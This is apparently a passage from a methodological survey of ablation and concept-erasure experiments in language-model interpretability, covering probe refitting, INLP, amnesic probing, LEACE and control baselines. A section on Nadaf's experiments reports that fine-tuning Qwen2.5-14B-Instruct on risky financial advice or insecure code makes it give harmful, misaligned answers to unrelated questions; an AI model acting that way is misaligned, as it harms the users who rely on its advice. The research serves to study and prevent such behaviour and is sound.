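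The experiments covered models from the Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, and results were averaged over five runs with different worked examples. The largest model, Llama-3.1 70B, named the right concept in 74.6% of cases after one worked example and in 88.0% after 24. With 24 examples, restoring the subspace in a run with corrupted examples recovered most of the log-probability that the right word had lost. The recovery peaked near layer 40, at 90.9% when the examples' descriptions were corrupted and 87.8% when their words were.

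Another test transferred the difference between two concepts from one prompt to another. The researchers took the difference within the subspace between, for example, "sun" and "moon" under one set of worked examples. They then used a rotation learned from other concepts to fit this difference to the subspace under a different set, and added it to the activation for "sun" there. The transfer raised the log-probability of the new word relative to the old one by 17.1 at layer 44 and by 10.4 at layer 78. These effects were close to those from using the same prompt's subspace and well above those from random subspaces.

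Ablation had a much smaller effect, lowering the log-probability of the right word by a little over 1 at the most sensitive layers. This figure is not directly comparable with the transfer score, which includes the rise in probability of a word that was very improbable to begin with. Still, the contents of the subspace can strongly redirect the answer even though the model does fairly well without them, much as in the network with two copies of a bit.

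The effect may also be mild because the ablation was applied only at the last token. Xu and colleagues found that attention heads in the middle and late layers read the query description from the description's own tokens. The ablation left those tokens intact, so later heads could write some of the missing content back.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours directions with high variance, because it starts from the principal components. The learned subspace therefore probably has a larger energy share than random subspaces of the same dimension, which could explain some of the extra damage from ablating it. The same bias makes the isolation result less surprising, since keeping the subspace may keep much of what varies between inputs. They report comparable effects on antonyms, capitals, landmarks and national parks, and weaker effects in smaller models.

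### One subspace for two languages

Riemenschneider and Frank trained their small arithmetic models on two artificial languages with no tokens in common. They used five combinations of tasks and analysed 20 independently initialised models for each combination, all with at least 98% accuracy on held-out problems in both languages. For each language, they computed a separate eight-dimensional answer subspace, as described earlier. Each subspace reflects what distinguishes that language's answers and was not selected for how much damage its ablation causes.

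While a model answers in one of two languages, researchers can remove that language's own subspace, the other language's, one from an independently trained model, or a random one. If removing the other language's subspace does nearly as much damage as removing the language's own, both languages depend on overlapping directions. Removing the independently trained model's subspace tests whether the architecture or the training procedure leads every model to the same directions. If it does, overlap between the two languages would not show that they interact within one model. Removing a random eight-dimensional subspace of the 128-dimensional stream takes away 6.25% of the activation's energy on average, so it should leave most of the answer signal in place.

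Riemenschneider and Frank conclude that the two languages can share an answer subspace that affects the output, even when the model represents the numbers within it differently for each language. In models trained only on addition, the directions for the same answer in the two languages had an average cosine of 0.015, so they were almost unrelated. Training on a second operation, which returns the larger of two numbers, raised the average cosine to 0.843.

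This is because addition does not determine which number is which. Suppose every number in the second language stands for its double, modulo 113. The sum 3 + 4 = 7 becomes 6 + 8 = 14, which is also correct, and so does every other sum stay correct. There are 12,656 relabellings that preserve addition in this way. Taking the larger of two numbers removes the ambiguity. Doubling turns 50 into 100 and 60 into 7, so the larger result now comes from 50 instead of 60.

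In these models, ablation could therefore show that a subspace is necessary in both languages, while swaps show that it is not sufficient to carry an answer between them. In a model trained only on addition, removing the shared subspace should hurt performance in both languages. Copying its contents from a run in one language to a run in the other would usually produce the wrong number, because the same position represents a different answer in the second language. Riemenschneider and Frank found a closely related failure when they read activations from one language with the output tokens of the other.

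The near-total collapse after removing the wave-like number codes, described earlier, is the most thoroughly replicated of these results, since it occurred in every model under all five training conditions. Earlier work had already reverse-engineered the algorithm behind those codes, which is independent reason to believe that the directions represent numbers. The calendar experiment has no such support. Fadnavis and colleagues pushed the contents of their subspace towards another date, but they measured the shift only by comparing the result with the average contents for each day. They did not check whether the model's answer changed to match. Their ablation shows that Gemma cannot answer the duration questions once those four dimensions are set to zero, but it does not show that the dimensions represent a date or a duration.

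## Erasure experiments that remove a variable until no linear probe can read it

An ablation can show whether a model needs a particular subspace without showing whether it needs the variable that the subspace carries. Gemma, for example, did not need the calendar probe's directions, but it may still have needed the date, which other directions could also have carried. Testing whether a model needs a variable requires removing it from every direction that carries it.

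*Refit the Probe* illustrates the difference with the state h = (y, y), which stores the same bit twice, like the two-copy network described earlier. If a probe has learned to read the first copy, ablating its direction leaves (0, y). The model then fails if its later layers use the first copy, but answers as before if they use the second. In both cases a new probe could still read y from the second copy, so neither result shows whether the model needs y.

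### The refit check

Training a new probe on the ablated activations shows whether the ablation removed the variable. The old probe cannot show this, because the ablation makes its output the same for every input even if the variable is still present.

*Beyond Accuracy* compared probes trained before and after the removal of subspaces meant to carry the language of a maths problem. At some layers, the old probe's accuracy fell almost to the level obtained with shuffled labels, while new probes stayed close to their maximum accuracy. Removing directions fitted without any language labels also disrupted the old probe, so its failure was weak evidence of where the language was stored. The study also notes that subtracting only part of a component cannot, in principle, erase a variable, because a new probe can scale up what remains, multiplying it by ten if the ablation removed 90%.

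*Refit the Probe* ran the check on small models trained to report parity, permutations or bracket depth. It covered five architectures, including a transformer and Mamba, which has no attention and carries a running state through the text. Each combination of architecture and task was trained four times, giving 60 models. In 58 of them, a new probe trained after one probe direction was ablated came within 0.02 of the original accuracy. For the transformer trained on bracket depth, probe accuracy was 1.000 before and after the ablation. New probes also recovered accuracy when the ablation removed every direction the first probe used (ten for a variable with eleven values).

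Removing that one direction still cut the bracket transformer's task accuracy by close to a third, even though a new probe could read the depth perfectly. On parity and permutations the paper reports losses of 0% to 4.9%, which a researcher might take as evidence that the models do not use these variables. Both patterns fit the two-copy example. But the size of the losses is uncertain, because an appendix gives much larger ones for removing a single direction, 32% for the parity transformer and 64% for the bracket transformer.

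The check is valid only if the probe reads the same vector that the ablation changes. This is easy to get wrong with Pythia, a family of open transformers, because the standard software returns the last layer's state after a final normalisation, while an ablation usually edits the state before normalisation.

### Iterative nullspace projection

If a new probe can still read the variable, its directions can be removed too. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, turned this into an algorithm called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

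1. Train a linear probe, with weight matrix W, to predict the variable.
2. Project the activations onto the nullspace of W, the set of vectors h for which Wh = 0. This removes every direction that the probe uses.
3. Train a new probe on the projected activations and remove its directions as well.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common value.

Each new probe uses directions orthogonal to those already removed. Together, the probes' directions span a subspace that researchers can ablate while the model runs.

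One round may not be enough. Suppose h = (y, y + e), where y is +1 or −1 and e is an independent variable that is +0.5 or −0.5. The best linear predictor of y uses only the first number, because the second also contains e. Removing the first number leaves (0, y + e), and a new probe can still read y perfectly because y + e always has the same sign as y. A second round leaves (0, 0), which erases y but also unintentionally erases e.

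Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words, using words with a strong male or female association. A linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly before INLP and with 49.3% accuracy after 35 rounds. A small neural network trained on the vectors after erasure still reached 85.0%. Ravfogel and colleagues expected this because INLP removes only what a linear classifier can use.

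They also warn that erasing a variable across a whole dataset may not erase it within subsets. For example, a linear probe may be unable to read gender across a full set of biographies but still able to read it among those of nurses. Similarly, a model could keep using a variable within one type of prompt after researchers had erased it across all prompts.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test what information a language model needs, with a control that removed the same number of random directions. Their model was BERT, which predicts hidden words from the words on both sides. They erased one grammatical property at a time from the final representation, just before BERT predicts the word. Without ablation, BERT predicted about 57% of the hidden words correctly (57.0% in the data for the first three properties below and 57.7% for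 the others).

| Erased property | Directions removed | Accuracy after erasure | Accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 820 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 675 | 6.0% | 24.7% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 240 | 33.3% | 54.6% |
| Type of named entity | 95 | 48.4% | 56.9% |
| Start of a phrase | 35 | 56.9% | 57.5% |
| End of a phrase | 52 | 56.2% | 57.3% |

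The count of directions is the number of rounds times the number of classes, so it can exceed the 768 dimensions of BERT's state. For grammatical relations, both procedures destroyed nearly all of BERT's performance, so comparing them can't show whether BERT needs those relations. The result is clearest for the 12 parts of speech, where random removal lowered performance by 2.4 points and erasure lowered it by 23.7.

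Erasing phrase boundaries had almost no effect, although a probe could identify the start of a phrase with 86% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer. In a second experiment, in which BERT could see the word it had to predict, erasing phrase boundaries slightly improved its accuracy. Across the six properties in that experiment, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with the damage from erasure. The main finding of Elazar and colleagues was that a model does not necessarily use a property just because a probe can read it easily.

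The errors suggest that the erasure did affect grammar. Erasing the distinctions among 12 parts of speech lowered accuracy on conjunctions such as "and" from 78% to 4% and on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. BERT began to predict nouns and verbs where function words belonged, as we would expect if it had lost information about parts of speech.

Elazar and colleagues ran another control to test whether INLP had removed more than the property. They supplied the correct label as an extra input, retrained the word-prediction layer, and checked whether accuracy recovered. Accuracy reached only 20.5% for grammatical relations, which suggests that INLP had removed much else. It reached 66.5% for the 12 parts of speech, well above the original 57.0%. But the correct part of speech is a strong hint about a hidden word, so accuracy could recover even if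 INLP had removed other useful information.

They also erased properties from earlier layers and trained new probes on later layers. When BERT's input included the word, erasing the 12 parts of speech from any of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of probes on later layers by only 6 to 13 points. Erasing them from the second half of the network lowered it by 17 to 46 points. Later layers can evidently rebuild much of what an early erasure removes, perhaps from non-linear traces or from other tokens.

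### Erasing a variable with fewer directions

INLP often removes far more directions than it needs to. *LEACE* (2023) proves that linear probes trained with a convex loss, such as logistic regression, do no better than a constant guess exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the variable. The averages of K classes differ along at most K − 1 directions, so removing K − 1 directions is always enough, which means one direction for a binary variable.

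INLP usually doesn't make the class averages equal in one step, because the probe's direction usually differs from the line between them. In the example h = (y, y + e), the averages are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), but the first probe's direction is (1, 0). Removing that direction still leaves different averages, (0, 1) and (0, −1).

Mean projection, introduced in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), removes the direction between the average embeddings of two classes. In the paper's tests on word embeddings, one projection kept linear classifiers from detecting gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did, and it changed the relations between other words less.

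LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. For a binary variable its formula reduces to

h − δ × (δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

where δ is the difference between the two class averages, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance of the activations. It estimates the variable along the direction that predicts it best, Σ⁻¹δ, and then subtracts that estimate along δ. These two directions generally differ, so LEACE is not an ordinary subspace ablation. In the example it estimates y from the first number and subtracts (y, y), which leaves e intact:

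| Method | Directions removed | State left | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 2 | (0, 0) | 2.25 |
| Mean projection | 1 | (−e/2, e/2) | 2.125 |
| LEACE | 1 | (0, e) | 2 |

A model that had to report e by subtracting the first number from the second would fail after INLP and succeed after the other two. A researcher who used only INLP would wrongly conclude that the task depends on y.

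The choice of method also changes the results in BERT. To erase part-of-speech information from one layer, LEACE needed to remove 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360, and a new probe could still do better than guessing. INLP damaged word prediction most at layer 6, whereas LEACE damaged it most at layer 11 and only mildly up to layer 8. The random control removed 18 directions, which is a fair comparison for LEACE but far too small a removal to compare with INLP. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that random removal did more damage than INLP in two of three cases. Under the criteria of amnesic probing, such a result provides no evidence that the model uses the property. Random removal never did more damage than mean projection or LEACE.

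Because LEACE changes so little, it can be applied at every layer in turn, which prevents later layers from restoring a variable in linear form. *LEACE* reports this experiment for parts of speech in seven language models, with prediction loss measured in bits per byte of text. The loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 in LLaMA 7B and from 0.62 to 3.20 in Pythia 12B. Removing the same number of random directions at every layer left LLaMA's loss at 0.69 and raised Pythia's to 0.63.

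They take this as strong evidence that language models rely on linearly encoded parts of speech. The random control is weak here, though, because removing so few random directions hardly changes a state with thousands of dimensions. And 3.20 bits is worse than the 2.66 bits of a predictor that uses only token frequencies. Losing the parts of speech should not make prediction worse than that, so some of Pythia's loss probably comes from disrupting later layers with activations unlike any they received in training.

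### Features that correlate with the variable

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that INLP can destroy features that are only correlated with the variable in the data. They consider an ideal case in which one set of features encodes the variable and alone separates its two values perfectly, while another set encodes the model's task. They prove that a max-margin probe will use the task features, even though these don't improve its accuracy, if they help separate the examples nearest its decision boundary. Such a probe places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, and giving the task features some weight increases that distance. Removing the probe's direction then damages the task features too.

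Their experiments tested this on classifiers that could not have been using the variable, because each was trained only on examples where the variable had a single value. Erasing the variable should therefore have made no difference to accuracy. In one test, the classifier judged whether a sentence contained a number word, and INLP removed information about the sentence's length. Accuracy eventually fell to 50%, the level of guessing, and it fell faster when length and number words were more strongly correlated. In another test, the classifier judged whether one sentence contradicted another, and INLP removed information about the presence of negation words such as "never". Accuracy fell to the level of guessing at every level of correlation except zero.

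Amnesic probing would have indicated that all these classifiers used the erased variable. Comparing the performance drop with the drop from removing random subspaces would not have helped, because INLP had systematically removed task features and random directions seldom carry much of them.

LEACE avoids INLP's unnecessary removals, but it can still remove task features that correlate with the erased variable. If long sentences contain number words more often than short ones, their average activation includes more of the number-word feature, and LEACE has to remove that difference to make the averages equal. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) discusses a variant, SPLINCE, that keeps the covariance between the activations and the task label while still preventing linear probes from reading the variable. A simpler remedy, when researchers can construct the data, is to fit the erasure on examples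 in which the variable and the task features are uncorrelated.

### Matched comparisons in small transformers and Pythia

*Refit the Probe* applied INLP to small models trained on sequences of 40 symbols and to pretrained models, and compared each erasure with random subspaces of equal dimension. The study fine-tuned the pretrained transformer, Pythia-160M, on the same tasks after replacing its input embedding and output layer. INLP removed at most 100 directions from the small models and at most 256 from the pretrained ones. The study ablated these directions at the first layer where a probe could read the variable about as well as at any other layer.

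The table gives chance-normalised drops for the transformers, averaged over four training runs:

| Model and task | Directions removed | Drop from erasure | Drop from random subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, bracket depth | 32 | 0.829 | 0.038 |
| Small transformer, bracket depth | 100 | 0.932 | 0.586 |
| Small transformer, parity | 32 | 0.516 | 0.000 |
| Small transformer, parity | 96 (average) | 0.945 | 0.001 |
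| Small transformer, permutations | 32 | 0.491 | 0.004 |
| Small transformer, permutations | 96 (average) | 0.968 | 0.039 |
| Pythia-160M, parity | up to 256 | 0.71 | 0.024 |
| Pythia-160M, bracket depth | 256 | 0.918 | 0.418 |

The bracket results show why comparisons should remove the same number of directions, k. Going from 32 to 100 directions increased the damage from erasure by 0.10 and the damage from random removal by 0.55, because 100 directions are most of a 128-dimensional state. The margin between them shrank from 0.79 to 0.35. If a study ended each erasure at INLP's own stopping point and then ranked tasks or models by the size of the drop, the ranking would partly reflect how much of the state was deleted. *Refit the Probe* therefore reports every small model at 32 directions as well as at its own stopping point.

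A shared k of 32 is too small to erase bracket depth. Even after 100 directions were removed, new probes could still read the depth with 31% accuracy. Chance is 9% for eleven equally common depths, and about 24% for guessing the most common depth at each position. The large margin at 32 directions therefore shows that the model needs that subspace, but not that it needs every linear trace of the depth. At 100 directions the erasure was closer to complete, but the control was no longer harmless, so neither value of k cleanly tests whether the model needs the variable for this task.

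On parity and permutations, the random control stayed near zero even at 96 directions, so these comparisons look much cleaner. They are also less surprising, because both ablations took place after the last of the four layers and the variable was the answer the model had to give. Only a normalisation step and a linear output layer should remain at that point, and a linear output layer is much like a probe. If no linear probe could read the parity, we would expect the model to fail. The experiment confirms that the single-direction result was misleading, but it is little evidence of how the earlier layers use parity.

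Bracket depth is the more interesting case because the ablation came after the first layer, and the three later layers could have rebuilt the count from the individual brackets but mostly did not. However, those layers also need other information, such as which symbols were brackets of which kind, and removing 32 directions chosen by successive probes may have erased some of it.

INLP had to remove more directions from Pythia than from the small models, on average 140 for parity. The theorem in *LEACE* shows that removing one direction is enough to erase a binary variable linearly at any width, so the count partly reflects how INLP searches. It may also reflect the paper's explanation, that a wider state holds the variable more redundantly. Repeating the experiment with LEACE would show how much of the 0.71 remains when the ablation removes parity and little else.

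Of the 16 pretrained runs, including those on Mamba-130M, only four reached chance probe accuracy within 256 removed directions, and all four were on parity. In Pythia, new probes still read bracket depth with 42% accuracy at the end. *Refit the Probe* treats the drops in the incomplete runs as lower bounds on the drops that complete erasure would cause. This is reasonable if INLP is used to finish the erasure, but a method that removes fewer directions could erase the variable completely and do less damage.

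The results also varied widely between training runs. Pythia averaged 0.71 on parity with a standard deviation of 0.35, and the small transformer averaged 0.516 at 32 directions with a standard deviation of 0.42. With four runs each, the averages support the broad finding that erasure does more damage than random removal, but not fine comparisons between models.

### Complete linear erasure at no cost

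In one small Mamba model, INLP removed 23 directions from the last layer, after which a new probe predicted parity with 51.4% accuracy, close to chance. The model still solved the task as well as before. This was the only run among the small models in which a completed erasure had no effect. The other Mamba models varied widely, and the average drop on parity was 0.46 with a standard deviation of 0.40.

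The model almost certainly needed parity at that layer, even though the erasure result suggests otherwise, because it had to compute its answer from the state there and the answer was the parity. The information must therefore have survived in some form that the probe missed. The normalisation before the output layer could have made it usable in two ways. It divides each state by a measure of its size, so it could turn a difference in size between the states for odd and even inputs, which a linear probe cannot use, into a difference that the output layer can use. It could also enlarge a faint linear signal that the probe overlooked because the probe's training penalised large weights. *Refit the Probe* does not report which of these, if either, occurred.

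Even without a normalisation step, newly trained probes can score at chance when a linear rule could still predict the variable. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that a linear score can be informative even if its average is the same for both classes. Suppose the value along a direction is 0 for every even input, and for odd inputs is 1 three quarters of the time and −3 otherwise. Both averages are 0, so logistic regression learns nothing from it. But the rule "odd if above 0.5" is right for every even input and three quarters of the odd ones, or 87.5% of the time if the two are equally common.

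Non-linear information is even harder to rule out. *Refit the Probe* found that, on intact activations at the layers it studied, small neural networks read the variables at most 0.75 points better than linear probes. But a small gap on intact activations does not rule out a larger one after erasure. In Ravfogel and colleagues' experiment, a neural network still predicted gender with 85.0% accuracy after linear accuracy had fallen to chance. Researchers have also tried to erase variables so that non-linear probes cannot read them, but found that protection against one type of probe does not transfer well to another. *LEACE* conjectures that no general solution is feasible without detailed knowledge of how the data were generated, because in the worst case an activation could hold the variable in effectively encrypted form.

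## Which baseline rules out which explanation

Apart from its connection to the variable, a learned subspace tends to hold more of the activation's energy than a uniformly random one, and a fitting procedure has picked it from a huge number of alternatives. Either difference could make ablating it more damaging, so each needs its own control.

| Control | Explanation ruled out if the learned subspace does more damage | Explanations left open |
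|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random subspaces | Removing any k directions here does this much damage | More energy removed; a search that favours damaging directions |
| Random subspaces with the same energy share | The damage depends only on how much was removed | A search that favours damaging directions |
| Top k principal components | The damage depends only on how much variance was removed | A search that favours damaging directions |
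| Random subspaces within the leading principal components | Any directions with high variance would do | A search that favours damaging directions; remaining differences in energy |
| Subspaces fitted to permuted labels | The fitting method finds damaging directions whatever the labels | More energy removed |
| Subspaces trained with the same objective on an irrelevant target | The objective finds damaging directions whatever the target | More energy removed |

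None of these controls can rule out that the ablation's effect comes from a second variable in the same learned subspace as the intended one, because the ablation removes both. Researchers have to name a candidate variable and test it separately.

### Equal dimension without equal energy

Nadaf acknowledges that a uniformly random control leaves some explanations open. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice also makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Nadaf repeated the fine-tuning while removing a four-dimensional persona subspace at each of three layers. These subspaces came from the original model and captured the contrast, described earlier, between reckless and cautious speakers.

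For the final test, Nadaf stopped removing the subspaces and had another language model judge the answers. After ordinary fine-tuning, 27.7% of answers were misaligned, compared with none after fine-tuning without the persona subspaces. Removing random four-dimensional subspaces at the same layers during fine-tuning left the rate at 27.5%, so removing four arbitrary directions is not enough to prevent the harmful behaviour.

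However, the random control matches the persona subspaces only in dimension, layers and operation. Nadaf acknowledges that it does not match their share of the activation's energy, and that the experiment therefore cannot separate "these directions in particular" from directions that the model uses heavily. Four random directions out of 5,120 hold 0.078% of an activation's energy on average. Nadaf does not report the persona subspaces' share, but a check made beforehand gives a rough minimum. At least one persona direction typically had a component of 5% or more of the activation's usual length, which is at least 0.25% of its energy. That is about three times the random subspace's expected share, and the true mismatch could be much larger.

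General damage is an unlikely explanation, because the judge's average coherence score rose from 85.9 to 96.3 when the persona subspaces were removed during fine-tuning. But removing other heavily used directions might also have blocked the change in behaviour. Nadaf had built subspaces for writing style and for topic with the same method, dimension and number of prompt pairs. Removing those during fine-tuning would have been a stricter control, but the paper doesn't list this experiment.

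Nadaf tested the rival explanation that removing the persona subspaces may have worked by weakening the model's default assistant character. The subspaces overlap with a direction that represents this character (average cosine 0.565). When Nadaf took that direction out of the persona subspaces and repeated the fine-tuning, the misalignment rate was again 0.0%.

### Matching the energy

Zhao (2025), in *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, measured how much more variance a learned direction can account for than a random one. Zhao fitted a linear probe to the representations of five models to predict the scores of 636 sentences, which ranged from −5 for despair to 5 for peace and compassion. The probe's direction accounted for between 1.63% and 4.82% of the variance, depending on the model, while random directions accounted for between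 0.049% and 0.259% on average. In every model, the probe's direction accounted for more variance than any of 500 random directions.

The probe's direction held more variance than a random one, from about 6 times as much in MiniLM (384 dimensions) to almost 100 times as much in Qwen2.5-3B (2,048 dimensions). The gap was larger in Qwen partly because a random direction's share of the variance shrinks as the state gets wider, so uniformly random controls tend to be weakest in large models.

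Zhao also removed the probe's direction and trained new probes on what remained. In one model, the share of variance in the scores that a probe could explain fell from 79% to 50%. But Zhao didn't have any model continue its computation from the altered representations, so the experiment measures how much of the variance a new probe can still explain and can't show whether the direction is necessary for a language model's output.

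The simplest way to match energy in an ablation experiment is to remove more random directions. The calendar subspace in Gemma held 3.8% of the activation's energy, and a random subspace needs about 87 of the 2,304 dimensions to hold as much. But this control no longer matches the calendar subspace in dimension, so it may remove parts of many more variables.

A second way keeps the dimension fixed and tilts the control towards directions with high variance. Take a random direction a among the leading principal components and a random direction b among the remaining ones. The variance along cos φ × a + sin φ × b is then

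cos²φ × V_a + sin²φ × V_b

where V_a and V_b are the variances along a and b. Suppose a holds 10% of the total variance, b holds 0.02%, and the learned direction holds 4.82%. The control matches it when cos²φ = (4.82 − 0.02) / (10 − 0.02) = 0.48, which means an angle of about 46°. Repeating this with new random choices of a and b gives as many matched controls as needed. This version suits mean ablation, which removes only variation around the mean. For zero ablation, the match should also include the mean itself.

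A third baseline moves each activation as far as the learned ablation does, but in a random direction. This matches the size of the change, but it adds unrelated content instead of removing content as the learned ablation does.

Nadaf used this kind of control for the opposite intervention, adding the main persona direction to the original model. Shifting the activations by 30% of their typical length made 45.4% of answers misaligned, while a random shift of the same length produced no misaligned answers. At 50%, 4.7% of answers were coherent after the persona shift, compared with 86.9% after the random one. The size of the shift therefore cannot explain the effect of adding the persona direction. The ablation experiment has no equivalent control.

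Energy matching is not always possible. If the learned subspace is close to the top k principal components, no other subspace of the same dimension holds as much variance. And if most of the variance lies in a few directions, a matched control will often overlap with the learned subspace. Some of the control's damage may then come from removing the variable itself, which makes it harder to show that removing the learned subspace does more damage.

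### Are principal components a control or a rival?

The top k principal components hold the most variance that any k directions can. If ablating a learned subspace does more damage than ablating them, the amount of variance removed cannot be the reason. Ablating the calendar subspace caused a drop of 42 points, compared with 18.5 for the top four components. The comparison is not quite complete, because Fadnavis and colleagues used zero ablation, which also removes the mean activation, and the calendar subspace may have held more of it. They had also selected this subspace for the damage its removal causes.

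Gokul and Meher (2026), in *ORION*, report a case in which the principal components did far more damage than the learned subspace. They trained small transformers to follow a series of folds in a sheet of paper and work out which cells a punch through the folded sheet would pierce. During training, extra output heads also had to predict the exact state of the sheet after each fold. Gokul and Meher had registered a prediction in advance: ablating the subspace that a probe uses to read this state would do more damage than ablating a random one. These are the results for eight-dimensional subspaces at the final layer, where accuracy without ablation was 0.882:

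| Ablated subspace | Drop in accuracy | Accuracy after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Probe subspace | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| Random subspace | 0.005 | 0.877 |
| Top eight principal components | 0.150 | 0.732 |

The paper describes these figures as changes of +0.000, +0.005 and +0.150, but they must be drops in accuracy. Adding 0.150 to 0.882 would give an accuracy above 1, and the paper elsewhere describes the same results as a loss of accuracy.

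The prediction failed. The probe's directions were not necessary, although training had rewarded the model for making the state of the sheet easy to read. The state might still affect the answer if another copy exists outside those eight directions.

The principal components are not a neutral control, but their drop of 0.150 shows that removing eight directions at this layer can hurt the model, so the null result doesn't simply mean that the layer is insensitive. We can't tell whether the components did more damage because they carry what the model needs for its answer or because ablating them removed much more of the state. Gokul and Meher found that 26 components held 90% of the variance at the final layer, so the top eight must have held at least 28%. A random eight-dimensional subspace of the 384 dimensions holds 2.1% on average.

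In *H-Probes*, by contrast, ablating a six-dimensional probe subspace at layer 31 lowered accuracy about as much as ablating the top six principal components of the model's written reasoning. The model, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, had to find the shortest path between two nodes of a small tree. The subspace came from two probes, one trained to predict the distance between nodes and the other to predict a node's depth. Ablating the top six components at the tokens that name the nodes lowered accuracy somewhat more.

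These comparisons are not independent, because the researchers fitted the probes after reducing the activations at the node tokens to their top ten principal components. Any two six-dimensional subspaces of a ten-dimensional space share at least two dimensions, and if one of them is random, the expected average squared cosine of the principal angles between them is 0.6. We should expect the probe subspace to overlap heavily with the top six components at the node tokens, even if it encodes nothing about trees.

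The same choice makes the uniformly random control very easy to beat. The ten components held about 90% of the variance at most layers, so a random six-dimensional subspace within them would hold about 54% on average, compared with about 0.12% for one drawn from the model's full 5,120 dimensions. Random subspaces within the ten components would have been a fairer control, but the study didn't include any. They would show whether ablating the directions the probes found does more damage than ablating typical high-variance directions.

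Another result in the paper makes this control more important. When the researchers kept 50 components instead of 10, the probes predicted the tree structure better, but ablating their subspace changed the model's outputs much less. The paper suggests that the larger space mixes relevant structure with noise. Alternatively, the 10-component ablation may have been damaging mainly because those components confined the probes to high-variance directions.

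Whether principal components are a fair control depends on the result. If ablating the learned subspace does more damage than ablating the principal components, that is strong evidence against the variance explanation, because the principal components capture more variance. If it does equal or less damage, the result is ambiguous, since the principal components may contain the variable too. For example, at tokens that name nodes in a tree, much of the variation between activations may well concern the nodes' positions, in which case the principal components are also a candidate for the subspace that carries the variable.

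Researchers can separate the probe subspace's contribution from that of the surrounding space by ablating only the directions outside the probe subspace. In *H-Probes*, that would mean removing the four directions of the ten-dimensional space that lie outside the probe subspace, and comparing the damage with that from removing random four-dimensional subspaces of the same space. If removing those four directions did little damage, the case for the probe subspace would be stronger.

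### Controls that go through the same fitting

A permuted-label control shuffles the labels among the training examples, fits a new subspace in the same way, and ablates it. The shuffled labels have no real connection to the activations, so any damage must come from the fitting method, the shape of the data or the ablation itself.

Zhao used this control for the sentence scores. In Qwen2.5-3B, removing the direction fitted to the real scores lowered the share of variance that a new probe could explain from 78% to 27%. Removing a direction fitted to shuffled scores left it at 78%. The drop is therefore not a general effect of removing a direction fitted by this method. But the shuffled directions held much less variance than the real one, so the drop could still be due to the amount of variance removed.

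The energy of a permuted-label direction also depends on how the probe was trained. Suppose the activations vary along two directions, with variances of 4 and 1. A uniformly random direction holds 50% of the total variance on average. A direction from linear regression on shuffled labels holds 40% on average, because the regression gives more weight to the coordinate that varies less. With a very strong penalty on large weights, the average rises to 60%. Researchers should therefore measure the energy of permuted-label controls before treating them as matched.

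For a subspace trained by gradient descent, the closest control uses the same objective on an irrelevant target. If the objective rewards damage, as in the calendar experiment, one could train four directions to stop the model from naming capital cities and then ablate them on the calendar questions. If calendar accuracy also collapsed, the training would seem to find a general weak point. The control also needs a check on its own target, because if its training failed, the directions may differ little from the random ones it started with.

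A separate experiment by Nadaf shows how much this kind of control can change a conclusion. It concerned directions in the space of the model's weights. Nadaf measured the cosine between the first step of fine-tuning on a dataset and the change in weights that would most increase the model's preference for misaligned answers:

| Direction | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.0000029 |
| First step on insecure code | 0.0194 |
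| First step on the same code, presented as educational | 0.0179 |
| First step on harmless chat | 0.0235 |

The random baseline shows only that a training step on real text differs from a random change to the weights. Insecure code has a cosine almost 7,000 times as large as the random direction's, but harmless chat has an even larger one. The evidence that the intent behind the code matters is the small gap between the cosines for the two versions of the code, 0.0194 and 0.0179.

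A trained control is also misleading if it differs from the main experiment in a second respect. Gokul and Meher trained four controls whose extra output heads learned random, shuffled or otherwise altered targets, and a fifth with no extra heads but more training. In a second task, where the model follows shifts in the rows and columns of a grid, they tested larger grids and longer sequences than those in training. The full model scored 0.225 and the controls scored between 0.034 and 0.052. Gokul and Meher conclude in the main text that the model benefits only from learning the exact states.

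However, the full model used rotary position embeddings, which encode token positions, and none of the controls did. A model with rotary embeddings and no extra heads scored 0.224, almost the same as the full model. A model with the correct targets but no rotary embeddings scored 0.038, no better than the controls. The difference therefore comes from the position encoding and provides almost no evidence about the targets.

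### The number of random draws

With N random subspaces, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random subspaces that do at least as much damage as the learned one) / (N + 1)

The added 1 counts the learned subspace itself, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/(N + 1), however large the learned drop is:

| Random draws | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.17 |
| 19 | 0.05 |
| 25 | 0.04 |
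| 99 | 0.01 |
| 200 | 0.005 |

With 25 random draws, a result reaches the conventional threshold of 0.05 only if no draw matches the learned subspace, since a single match gives 2/26 = 0.08. With 99 draws, up to four can match. Testing several layers requires more draws per layer. For example, if researchers test all 26 layers of a model and divide the 0.05 threshold by 26 to correct for the number of tests, they need at least 519.

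When labels are permuted, the number of distinct permutations can set a higher minimum p-value than the number of shuffles does. Nadaf shuffled the labels of four persona subspaces and four style subspaces to test whether the two groups were distinct. Eight subspaces can be divided into two labelled groups of four in only 70 ways, so the p-value cannot meaningfully fall below 1/70, or about 0.014, even after thousands of shuffles.

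Comparing a direction with only one random direction can be badly misleading. Steele and colleagues' hand-built direction was 24 times as effective as the weakest of the random directions they added to the activations, but less effective than the strongest.

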